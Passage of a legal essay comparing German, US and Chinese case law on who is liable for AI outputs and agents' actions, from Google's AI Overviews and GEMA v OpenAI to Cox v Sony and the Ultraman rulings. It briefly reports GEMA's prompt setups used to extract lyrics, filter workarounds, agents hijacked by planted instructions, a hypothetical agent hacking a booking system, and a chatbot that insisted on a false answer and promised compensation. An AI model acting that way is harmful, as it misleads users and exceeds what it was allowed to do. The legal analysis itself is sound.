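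On 12 June 2026 Google said that it would appeal and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The appeal goes to the higher regional court in Munich. German procedure allows no further appeal to the BGH in preliminary injunction cases, so the BGH could rule on these overviews only if the parties also went through full proceedings.

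### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a claim about the same kind of text. The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026), part of a perfume group, objected to lists of "scent twins", cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. The published judgment does not name the search company, but it describes AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's search chatbot. When users asked for imitations of a particular perfume, the AI named suppliers and linked to their sites. Paid advertisements for imitations sometimes appeared above the overview.

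The perfume company relied mainly on its trade marks. A trade mark owner can stop only someone who uses the mark in his own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The Berlin court found neither. It thought a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect the search company to write its own content. The text's content depends on what other people have published. The advertisements made no difference, because the Court of Justice of the European Union had held in 2010 that a search engine does not itself use a trade mark by selling it to advertisers as a keyword.

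Much of the difference between the two cases comes from the law and the facts. A trade mark claim requires commercial use, whereas a false statement can damage a publisher's reputation even if it advertises nothing. The perfume lists also accurately summarised the imitators' websites. And the perfume company expressly did not accuse the search company of ignoring a notice, so the court did not have to consider indirect liability.

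The two courts do contradict each other on control. The Munich court treated Google's influence over the algorithm as a reason to attribute the text to Google. The Berlin court saw no decisive influence, because the algorithm only selects whatever fits the question. It contrasted this with a shop's internal search engine, whose operator had used trade marks as keywords and chosen the results by analysing customers' behaviour. By that reasoning, a company whose AI shopping assistant steers users towards the company's own goods would be more exposed to liability than the operator of a general search engine. Grünecker prefers the Berlin view because it is closer to the usual European distinction between those who provide content and those who pass it on.

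### Chatbots that speak for a company

Some earlier cases were easier because the AI's statements appeared on a company's own account or website. On 6 August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, and the post claimed that the federal government provided a large share of its funds. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact obtained a temporary injunction against xAI.

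LG Hamburg (2025) addressed the AI in only a few sentences. The court reasoned that readers would take the post as fact, especially since Grok describes its answers as based on facts. It found that xAI operated the account and had at least adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. xAI had a chance to defend the truth of the statements but did not. The order contains no discussion of a notice or a duty to check, and the legal database that published it lists its finality as unknown.

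The higher regional court in Hamm ruled on a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors. The chatbot allegedly called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, which they were not, and a consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court prohibited the claims and held the doctors responsible regardless of the data behind the answers, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was a third party. It allowed an appeal to the BGH, which may therefore rule on chatbots before it rules on overviews.

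DLA Piper thinks courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, but the courts in Munich, Hamburg and Hamm ordered companies to stop and did not award damages. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno adds a 2025 Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and sees the courts converging on the idea that whoever controls the system is responsible for it. The Berlin decision does not fit that pattern.

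### When the user asks for the infringing text

In GEMA's case against OpenAI, users had asked for the disputed output, whereas the people searching for Verlagshaus24 had not asked Google to defame it. GEMA, a music rights society, complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by the title. For some tests, they also set up custom versions of the chatbot and described them as experts who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them in full.

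On 11 November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA. It found infringement both in the model itself, which had memorised the lyrics, and in its outputs. According to the headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the operator is responsible for the outputs because it has *Tatherrschaft*, a criminal law term for control over the commission of an act. That control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but asking a simple question does not count as provoking it.

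The Munich court treated OpenAI as a perpetrator and ordered it to stop the infringements, disclose its revenue from them and compensate GEMA for its losses. This puts OpenAI in a much worse position than the auction sites, which owed no damages. However, as PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) notes, the court dismissed GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The case is now before Munich's higher regional court.

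Much will depend on where that court draws the line between asking and provoking. A user who needs twenty attempts and an elaborate pretext to get around a filter is much more plausibly the author of the infringement than one who simply asks. If the court agrees, a developer that makes its safeguards harder to get around would reduce both its own liability and the number of infringements.

### When tolerating abuse becomes a crime

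In all these cases a company could be liable without wanting the result, but criminal liability is different. In January 2026, when X users were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images, including images of minors, the University of Passau presented a study of when an AI provider commits a crime under German law. Computer scientists and criminal lawyers wrote it with a senior prosecutor from Bavaria's cybercrime unit.

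According to the university's summary by Haimerl (2026), the users who create child sexual abuse material are the main perpetrators. The provider can be guilty of aiding them only if it knows of the illegal content and acts intentionally, not just carelessly. However, German criminal law treats recognising a result as possible and accepting it as intent, so a provider can be guilty without wanting the images to exist. A provider that knowingly lets users make them and takes no suitable countermeasures risks criminal liability. A model that expressly permits revealing images can be evidence of aiding, and keeping servers abroad does not necessarily protect the company.

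The study also warns that a ban in the terms of use does not exempt a provider, and may count against it by showing that it knew of the risk. But a provider can know of a risk without accepting it. A company has good evidence that it did not accept the result if it bans abuse, builds effective filters and repairs them when they fail, but very little if it only writes the ban. Steffen Herbold, who led the research, said that the protections must be effective and state of the art, and questioned whether restricting Grok's image tool to paying users was an adequate response.

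### From statements to actions

All of these decisions concern words, music or pictures, but an agent can also delete files, cancel bookings and spend money. Suppose the agent that allegedly broke into a gym's booking software had done so for a German user, and the gym wanted an injunction against the developer.

The gym can make a strong case. Section 1004 covered physical interference long before courts applied it to statements, so it needs little extension to cover an agent's actions. The Munich court attributed the overview to Google because Google had introduced the system and had influence over its algorithms, and the same is true of a developer that runs an agent. The gap in protection is at least as serious here, because the user only wanted a place in a class and the agent is not a legal person. Responsibility could be divided using the reasoning in the GEMA judgment, so that the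 developer would keep control after a simple request like "Get me into the class", but the user would take it over by saying "Hack the booking system".

The developer of an agent has a good argument that its position differs from Google's and xAI's. Google published the overview on its own page, and xAI posted from its own account. An agent usually works through its user's accounts and in the user's name, so the reasoning from Hamburg and Hamm would point to the user, or to the business that deployed the agent. An action is also much harder to check than a summary. Google had the source pages, but a developer whose agent is about to delete a folder may have no way of knowing whether the folder belongs to the user or to a colleague who needs it. And if an outsider has hijacked the agent with planted instructions, the developer can argue, along the lines of the Berlin decision, that somebody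 else's text determined what happened.

Section 1004 also leaves out some victims. It protects property, reputation and other absolute rights, but a place in a fitness class is only a contractual claim against the gym. The customer whom the agent removed from the class may therefore have no claim under Section 1004, even if the gym does.

The gym's argument seems better where the developer runs the agent on its own servers, the user's request was innocent and the action plainly exceeded it. In such cases the developer can compare each planned step with the user's request before the agent takes it, which is close to what the Munich court expected of Google. This check would often catch an agent breaking into a booking system, but not one that deletes a colleague's folder because its user wrongly told it to.

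## Secondary copyright liability in the United States after Cox v. Sony

In the United States, a company can now know that a particular customer is infringing copyright, keep serving him, and often face neither a court order nor damages. A German file host that ignores a clear notice, by contrast, can expect at least a court order. The US position follows from *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026. The case was about music piracy, but AI companies soon began using it. *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the Singapore firm Nanonoble was citing it against Disney little more than two weeks after the decision.

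The American Copyright Act does not define when one person is liable for another's infringement. Federal courts developed the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). They recognize two forms, vicarious and contributory liability, and either can expose a contributor to much greater financial liability than German disturber liability did. A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

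### Supervision and profit

Vicarious liability in copyright grew out of employers' liability for their employees. A typical defendant was the owner of an entertainment venue where a band played songs without a licence. He may not have known which songs the band would play, but he could have stopped the music, and it helped to attract customers. The claimant has to prove that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it, but not that he knew about it.

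In a case against Meta, Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the main precedents on supervision and financial interest in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Supervision requires both a legal right and a practical ability to stop the infringement. The financial interest can be small compared with the whole business, but it must result from the infringement. In *Fonovisa* (1996), traders at a flea market sold counterfeit recordings. The operator had a direct financial interest because the recordings attracted visitors, who paid for admission, parking and food. The operator therefore faced damages, whereas the owner of a German market hall would face only an injunction. The music-sharing service Napster also had a direct financial interest, because its future revenue depended on its users and more music attracted more of them. In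 *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), the internet company AOL escaped vicarious liability because nobody could show that it had gained or lost subscribers because of the infringement.

### From the video recorder to file sharing

Contributory liability required knowledge rather than control. Before *Cox*, lower courts held a defendant liable if it knew of the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. An agency that knowingly advertised infringing works was liable under this rule. The rule was harder to apply to products with both lawful and infringing uses, because every photocopier maker knows that someone will use its machines to copy a whole book.

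The Supreme Court first dealt with such a product in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early video recorder. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law that protects the sale of ordinary articles of commerce. Selling the Betamax did not make Sony liable because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch it later. Sony also had no control over what its customers recorded, because its only contact with them was at the moment of sale.

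*Grokster* (2005) concerned software that let people share files directly with one another, mostly music and films shared without permission. The software had some lawful uses, but Grokster had marketed it to former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used it. The Court held that a company that takes active steps to encourage infringement is liable even if its product has lawful uses. It added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough to make Grokster liable without other evidence of intent.

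The amount of misuse mattered much less in the United States than in Germany, where 5 to 6 percent misuse was enough to place a strict duty on RapidShare. In *Grokster*, Justice Breyer wrote separately that about 10 percent lawful use was enough to satisfy the *Sony* rule.

Outside copyright, platforms won a similar victory in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). But that decision weighed knowledge and help on a sliding scale, so a platform that gave a terrorist group special assistance might still be liable. Justice Thomas wrote that opinion and, three years later, the one in *Cox*, which applies no such scale to copyright claims.

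### The billion-dollar verdict

Cox is an internet provider with millions of subscribers. A monitoring company working for copyright owners sent it more than 163,000 notices linking subscribers' connections to illegal file sharing. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reports that Cox had a policy against infringement, issued warnings and suspended some accounts. But it terminated only a handful of subscribers, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026).

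Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018. The next year a jury in Virginia found Cox liable for wilful contributory and vicarious infringement of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion. Stohr, in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, puts that at almost $100,000 per work.

The appeals court overturned the finding of vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online, and so did not profit directly from their piracy. The court upheld contributory liability because Cox kept supplying internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe. The law professor Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the court also threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages alone. Both sides then went to the Supreme Court, which agreed to hear only Cox's appeal on contributory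 liability, so the vicarious ruling stands.

All nine justices decided for Cox. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement through active steps, as in *Grokster*.
2. The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use, which is the *Sony* test.

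Cox had not promoted piracy, and people use the internet for many other things. Its knowledge of infringement did not count as intent, even though the notices identified particular accounts. Thomas reasoned that when Congress wants secondary liability, it usually writes it into the statute, so the Court should not extend it beyond its own precedents. The music companies objected that the statutory safe harbour, which requires providers to have a policy of terminating repeat infringers, would then have no effect. Thomas replied that a safe harbour is only a defence and does not create liability.

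Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that the music companies had not proved the necessary intent, but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026)). In her view, *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers now had no realistic prospect of secondary liability, and so little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. The disagreement could matter a good deal to AI developers, because Sotomayor's approach would allow a court to weigh how much an agent helped a known infringer, while Thomas's allows it to consider only what the developer intended, as shown by one of the two kinds of proof.

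The law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) argue in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the majority mischaracterised precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". Their criticism about intent has merit. In American tort law, a person usually intends a result if he knows that his actions are substantially certain to cause it, and Cox could be practically certain that some repeat infringers would infringe again. Cotropia and Gibson also foresee uncertainty in other areas of intellectual property. In trade mark law, the Supreme Court held in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982) that a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying somebody it knows is infringing. Unless courts extend *Cox* to trade marks, a developer that keeps serving a known seller of counterfeit handbags could be liable, even though it would not be liable for serving a known music pirate.

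### A student, a textbook and an agent

Suppose a student tells a general-purpose agent to find a pirated textbook, download it and send copies to her class. The publisher reports her account to the developer, which does nothing, and a week later she has the agent do the same with another book. Before *Cox*, the publisher could have argued that the developer knew about her infringement and materially contributed to it by continuing to run the agent. That argument now fails, because the agent also writes code and books train tickets, so the developer has not tailored it to infringement, and leaving an account open does not encourage anyone to infringe.

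The agent finds the book, downloads it and sends it out, which is far more than Cox did by carrying data. Under the majority's rule, however, the size of a contribution matters only if it helps to prove intent. The publisher might do better to argue that the developer made the copies itself, since *Cox* protects only those who contribute to somebody else's infringement. The developer would answer that direct infringement requires a volitional act and that the student chose the book. This resembles the dispute in Munich over whether OpenAI or its users controlled ChatGPT's output.

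The result changes if the developer advertises the agent as a way never to pay for a textbook again. The developer is then liable for inducement, however many lawful uses the agent has. An internal email, a demonstration video, or a system prompt that directs the agent toward pirate libraries could also show the developer's intent. Default settings can add to the evidence. In 2011 a New York court counted it against the file-sharing company LimeWire that its filter was off by default, although the court also had other evidence of the company's intent.

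Vicarious liability is the more serious risk for a developer that has not promoted infringement. A hosted agent runs on the developer's servers during the infringement, so the developer can refuse the task, stop it halfway or close the account. Terms of use usually reserve the right to do so, as OpenAI's did in December 2024. Sony had no such control over a Betamax once a customer had taken it home. A company that releases its model for others to download and run gives up most of this control and so avoids most of the vicarious risk, even if its model is easier to misuse.

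The developer could still argue that it has no practical ability to supervise millions of tasks at once. That argument is good if nothing distinguishes the pirated textbook from a licensed copy, but poor once the publisher has identified the student's account.

The publisher would probably find it harder to prove a direct financial interest. If every user pays the same monthly subscription, the developer can rely on the appeal court's reasoning about Cox's flat fee, because the student pays no more for copying textbooks than for writing essays. If the developer charges by the amount of computing used, each infringing task brings in a little money. A court might treat that money as direct profit, or as the ordinary price of a service that costs the same for lawful tasks. The publisher's best evidence would be that people subscribe because the agent gets them free books. A complaints procedure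 that closes the accounts of users who infringe would help the developer here, even though *Cox* does not require one to avoid contributory liability.

### AI companies in court

*Cox* quickly ended one group of claims against OpenAI. News publishers had argued that ChatGPT's users infringed copyright when the chatbot reproduced articles, and that OpenAI contributed by providing it. Judge Sidney Stein in New York had let such claims go ahead. In April 2025 he distinguished the Betamax case because OpenAI has a continuing relationship with its users. According to Courthouse News, he ruled in December 2025, on a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis, that OpenAI did not need to know of specific infringements and that widely publicised examples were enough to suggest that it knew or should have known.

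After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the news publishers' "material contribution" claims, and the publishers withdrew them instead of defending them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that Judge Stein then dismissed these claims against OpenAI and Microsoft with prejudice, so the publishers cannot bring them again. He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. He therefore did not have to decide whether those theories would have survived *Cox*. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claims over some newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so it may bring them again.

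These claims had another weakness even before *Cox*. In 2025 a court dismissed music publishers' contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic, though it let them amend their complaint. The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might get the company's AI to produce song lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Both kinds of claim require an actual infringement by somebody else, and a copyright owner usually cannot see what strangers type into a private chat. Proof may be even harder to get when an agent works inside its user's accounts.

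Disney and other studios are testing how much encouragement amounts to inducement in their case against Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim in July 2026. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In August Midjourney answered that the studios had no evidence of "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement and were relying partly on what third parties had done, as summarised in MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). Developers can avoid inducement through careful marketing if courts require an open invitation to infringe, but they will have to watch what their promotional examples show if courts accept hints as enough.

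Copyright owners have done better when they attacked a specific tool. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors challenged NeMo Megatron, a software toolkit for building language models. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit, like Cox's internet service, has many lawful uses. But the authors' claim targeted scripts within the toolkit that allegedly did nothing except download and prepare The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. In May 2026 the judge let the claim proceed because the scripts plausibly had no lawful use. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that he had to assume the allegations were true.

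This may be the most important of the new rulings for agents, because companies often extend agents with ready-made skills and connections to other services. A developer could be liable for a skill that only downloads from a pirate library, even if the agent as a whole has thousands of lawful uses. Courts have to limit this somehow, though, because a lawyer can describe almost any feature so narrowly that only its infringing use remains, and always accepting such descriptions would leave little of the *Sony* rule.

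Judge Lee's order of 11 June 2026 concerns Meta's own conduct. Two producers of adult films allege that the company used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download at least 2,396 of their films for AI training. Meta suggested that employees, contractors or visitors might have downloaded them for their own entertainment. Lee thought the download pattern pointed to an algorithm. Addresses linked to Meta had downloaded pornography and children's cartoons on the same day because the titles shared a word, and had downloaded episodes of *Ted Lasso* out of order. She let the direct, vicarious and contributory claims proceed. Under *Cox*, providing servers and network access would not have been enough for the contributory claim, but Meta had allegedly set up an algorithm and private servers suited to torrenting, which she regarded as active encouragement.

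On vicarious liability, Lee compared Meta's training data to Napster's music, since more and better data improves the models, which then attract more users. This reads "direct financial interest" broadly, but it does not easily extend to the student with her textbook, because her copying does not improve the agent in the way the films allegedly improved Meta's own product. The order would be more useful against a developer whose own research agents collected pirated material. MLex's coverage of *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case over Meta's torrenting, likewise suggests that *Cox* may apply less to a company's own downloading than to what its customers do.

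Six days after *Cox*, a California court let the photographer Michael Grecco proceed with claims against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 of his takedown notices. The court noted that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringements. That view is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion in *Cox*, because ignoring a notice neither encourages infringement nor makes a service more tailored to it. The California ruling may not last, but for now it gives developers a reason to answer complaints.

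In July 2026 another California judge dismissed a contributory claim against eBay, which had removed the listings reported to it. The claimant had no lawyer, so the case was a weak test of *Cox*. The internet law scholar Goldman observes in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* (2026) that American courts routinely rejected demands for a "stay-down" duty, which would require a company to keep removed material from reappearing, even before *Cox*, but that *Cox* lets a company win at the outset instead of after an expensive defence. In Germany, by contrast, Rolex succeeded in demanding such a duty.

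### Asking for a safer design

The copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed a different test in 2007, borrowed from product liability. A court would ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, meaning one that was feasible at the time and would have prevented enough harm to outweigh any loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, because the feasible changes to the Betamax would have interfered with lawful recording and done little for the studios.

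For generative AI, the test would have to cover how a company runs its service as well as how it designs the model. A court could consider whether the company filtered requests and outputs, had testers try to break its safeguards, closed the accounts of repeat infringers and let outside researchers examine the system. The standard would rise as better safeguards became available. A statute could also give companies that meet the standard some protection from vicarious liability, so that the control they need to enforce safeguards would no longer count against them.

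In the textbook case, the developer could have blocked well-known pirate libraries and closed the student's account after the publisher's notice. Both measures would cost little and barely affect other users, so the developer would probably be liable. Inspecting every document that any user gives the agent would be different, because it would reduce privacy and hinder ordinary work. The German duty to check involves much the same weighing.

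Courts cannot adopt this test for contributory infringement after *Cox*. The music companies essentially argued that disconnecting repeat infringers was a feasible alternative. Under the proposal, a court would have weighed the piracy this prevented against the harm of cutting off a whole household or university because of one person, and it could have ruled either way. Under *Cox*, a court does not reach that question, because a missing safeguard does not by itself prove inducement or tailoring. An appeal court had come close to the proposal in *Aimster* (2003), where it expected a file-sharing service to show that reducing infringement would have been disproportionately costly. That requirement seems unlikely to survive *Cox*. A rejected safeguard can still support other evidence of intent, as it did against LimeWire.

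Congress could still enact the proposal. The Congressional Research Service points out that it could define material contribution or the required knowledge by statute, as it has done for secondary liability in patent law. Congress would then have to address hindsight, because a trial may take place years after a model's release, when safeguards that were experimental at the time have become routine. Much of the evidence about what was feasible will also be in the developer's own files. Companies might also hesitate to develop a safeguard that a court could later hold them liable for not using. Access for outside researchers would help with both problems, since they could develop safeguards even if companies hesitated to, and their published work would show which safeguards existed at the time.

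## Chinese rulings on the duty of care of generative AI services

Chinese courts already apply a test much like the one Menell and Nimmer proposed for the United States. They consider whether a generative AI company took the precautions it reasonably could have. This duty of care resembles the German duty to check, except that a company that breaches it can owe damages even when it has not itself infringed anything. Some of the precautions come from a regulation of August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

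The first two rulings concern Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science fiction television series that is very popular in China. The Shanghai company that holds the Chinese licence brought both cases.

### A website that drew Ultraman on request

The defendant in Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) ran a chatbot that also made pictures for paying members. When a user asked for Ultraman, the chatbot produced an image very close to the original. The pictures came from another company's system, and the defendant argued that that company was responsible. The court rejected this argument, treated the defendant as the service provider, and held on 8 February 2024 that the defendant had itself infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. A deployer therefore cannot count on passing responsibility back to the developer.

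The court based its finding of infringement on the similarity of the pictures and on the character's fame, which meant that the defendant could have had access to the originals. It considered the company's safeguards when deciding what the company owed. According to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?*, the court found that the website gave right holders no easy way to complain, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* explains the requirement to warn users by their poor awareness that such pictures can infringe copyright.

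None of these three measures would have stopped the website from drawing Ultraman the first time. A filter might have, and the company added one as soon as it received the court papers. It blocked requests containing the word "Ultraman", but the claimant showed at trial that requests using "Tiga", the name of a character in the series, still got through. The court found this insufficient and ordered the company to stop the infringement. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, describe the order as requiring technical measures to prevent users from generating infringing content.

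The court awarded the claimant 10,000 yuan (about 1,270 euros) of the 300,000 it had asked for. It gave the company some credit for the filter and took into account that only paying members could get the pictures. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the company had not supplied the pictures itself. It also said the industry was too young for heavy duties, and that providers should take "reasonable and affordable precautions".

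### Users who trained their own models

In the Hangzhou case, users did much more to produce the images. The platform let them train LoRA models, small add-ons to a large image model. A user uploads pictures of a character, adjusts some settings and gets an add-on that makes the large model draw that character reliably. Some users trained add-ons on pictures of Ultraman and published them on the platform, where anyone could use them to generate new pictures.

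The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 that the platform was a contributor to the infringement, not a direct infringer, since users had supplied the pictures and decided what to publish. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), which translates the court's own summary, reports that a platform of this kind does not necessarily have to review in advance what users upload or share, and is liable only if it is at fault for the specific infringement. The court found that this platform should have known about the Ultraman models.

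One factor was the company's business model. The company had adapted open-source models for ordinary customers, charged membership fees and rewarded users for publishing their add-ons. The court expected such a company to know more about what people did with its service than the makers of the underlying models would. The infringement was also obvious, because Ultraman is famous and the add-ons appeared on the platform's home page under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", with cover pictures of the character.

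The court also considered how predictable the output was. A general image model gives somewhat random results, so its operator can rarely foresee a particular infringement. But an Ultraman add-on produces Ultraman every time, and other users can keep reusing it. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* reports that the platform had argued its training tool was neutral and had many lawful uses. That argument might well have succeeded in the United States after *Cox* for the platform as a whole, though not necessarily for an add-on with a single use.

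On prevention, the court noted that the user agreement said the company would not review uploads. After it was sued, the company blocked the material and began checking for intellectual property problems, and the court took this as proof that it could have done so earlier. This reasoning could discourage a company from improving its safeguards during a dispute. But later improvements also helped both defendants. They reduced the damages in Guangzhou, and the appeal court in Hangzhou treated them as evidence that the platform had not competed unfairly.

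The court ordered the platform to delete the Ultraman pictures and add-ons, stop offering them, take effective measures against new ones and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200). The claimant had again asked for 300,000 yuan. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court refused to order the platform to delete everything its users had uploaded. The claimant appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition, but the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024.

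The two courts treated paid membership in opposite ways. The Guangzhou court lowered the damages because membership limited how many people could reach the pictures, while the Hangzhou court set a higher duty of care because membership let the platform profit from its users' creations. Most developers of AI agents charge subscriptions, so courts could apply either argument to them.

In November 2025 the Jinshan District Court in Shanghai considered a similar case, in which a user of another platform had trained and published a LoRA model of Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. The user had to pay 50,000 yuan and the platform nothing, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court cleared the platform because it had a complaint mechanism, its user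 agreement contained clauses on intellectual property, and there was no evidence that it was at fault.

Users acted similarly in Hangzhou and Shanghai, so the platforms' own conduct probably decided the outcome. The Hangzhou platform also claimed to have a complaint procedure, but Hogan Lovells reports that the evidence did not clearly show one in a reasonably obvious place on its website. Requiring a visible complaint form is sensible and would cost platforms little, but like any notice procedure, it does not protect the first victim.

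### A chatbot that offered compensation

A person who acts on a chatbot's false answer often has no right comparable to that of a copyright owner whose picture has been copied. A man in Hangzhou discovered this after he asked a chatbot about applying to a university in June 2025 and it described one of the university's campuses incorrectly. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he gave it information from the university's website, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did so, seeking 9,999 yuan.

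The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, gives a detailed account. The offer of compensation was not binding because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's representative or messenger, and because the company had not used the chatbot to express its own intention. The second reason would be much weaker if a business set up an agent to negotiate with its customers.

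The man's main argument was that the false answer made the company liable. The court applied the ordinary rule of the Civil Code, under which he had to show fault, and rejected strict product liability for four reasons:

1. A chatbot is a service, not a product. It has no single specific use, and nobody has a workable standard for inspecting its quality.
2. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous.
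3. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer.
4. Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The third reason can support the opposite conclusion. The keeper of a dangerous animal is strictly liable partly because he cannot fully control it. A provider that cannot foresee its system's errors is still better placed than its users to reduce them or insure against them. The second reason is more convincing for a chatbot, but it is harder to apply to an agent that can delete files or spend money.

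Because the man claimed only financial loss, not damage to his property or reputation, the court could not infer a wrong from the harm alone. It had to decide whether the company had breached its duty of care. The court divided that duty into three parts.

The duty of care is strictest for toxic, harmful or illegal content that the law forbids. In a comment printed with the newspaper's report, the Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates such content. This makes fault-based liability for this content very close to strict liability.

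The second part is a duty to warn. A provider must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and must add a specific, timely warning when a question involves something serious, such as personal safety or property.

The third part requires the provider to try to make its output accurate, but not to guarantee accuracy. It must use the measures common in its industry, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the service must be about as reliable as the market average. Services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet a higher standard.

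The court found no fault because the company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval. The man also offered no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost any money, so his claim would probably have failed under strict liability too. The case is therefore a weak test of how much the choice between fault-based and strict liability matters.

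An industry-average standard demands little when every company has poor safeguards. A judge at the court argued in the same newspaper that standards will develop as courts keep deciding what counts as fault. That could happen, but if judges measure each company only against its competitors, the standard will rise only when the competitors improve.

### How missing safeguards become fault

Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) reports that Chinese judgments inform later courts but do not bind them, and that early rulings on generative AI follow two approaches. Some courts hold the provider liable for an infringing output whatever caused it, and consider the provider's control only when setting damages. Others find the provider liable only if it was actively involved or at fault. The Guangzhou ruling is closer to the first approach and the Hangzhou rulings to the second.

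The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because none of these courts needed evidence of what anyone at the company had thought. They compared the company's safeguards with those they expected of a service of that kind. The Hangzhou platform was at fault because it had left out measures it could have taken, while the chatbot company could show its warnings and technical measures and so was not at fault. The law did not presume fault in these cases, although the law professor Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, argues that it should when a company that processes personal data infringes somebody's rights. With or without such a presumption, the outcome depends largely on which measures the court expects.

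A developer can learn what to build from such a list, but not from a general duty to be careful. The list also favors measures that are easy to document. In *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, Liang advises AI providers to keep incident logs, dated versions of their warnings and records of how they handled complaints. These records help in court, but a company could have all of them and still run a service that often causes harm.

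### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in the court system's newspaper 人民法院报, reports that under the guidance courts must apply fault-based liability unless a statute expressly provides for liability without fault or for presumed fault.

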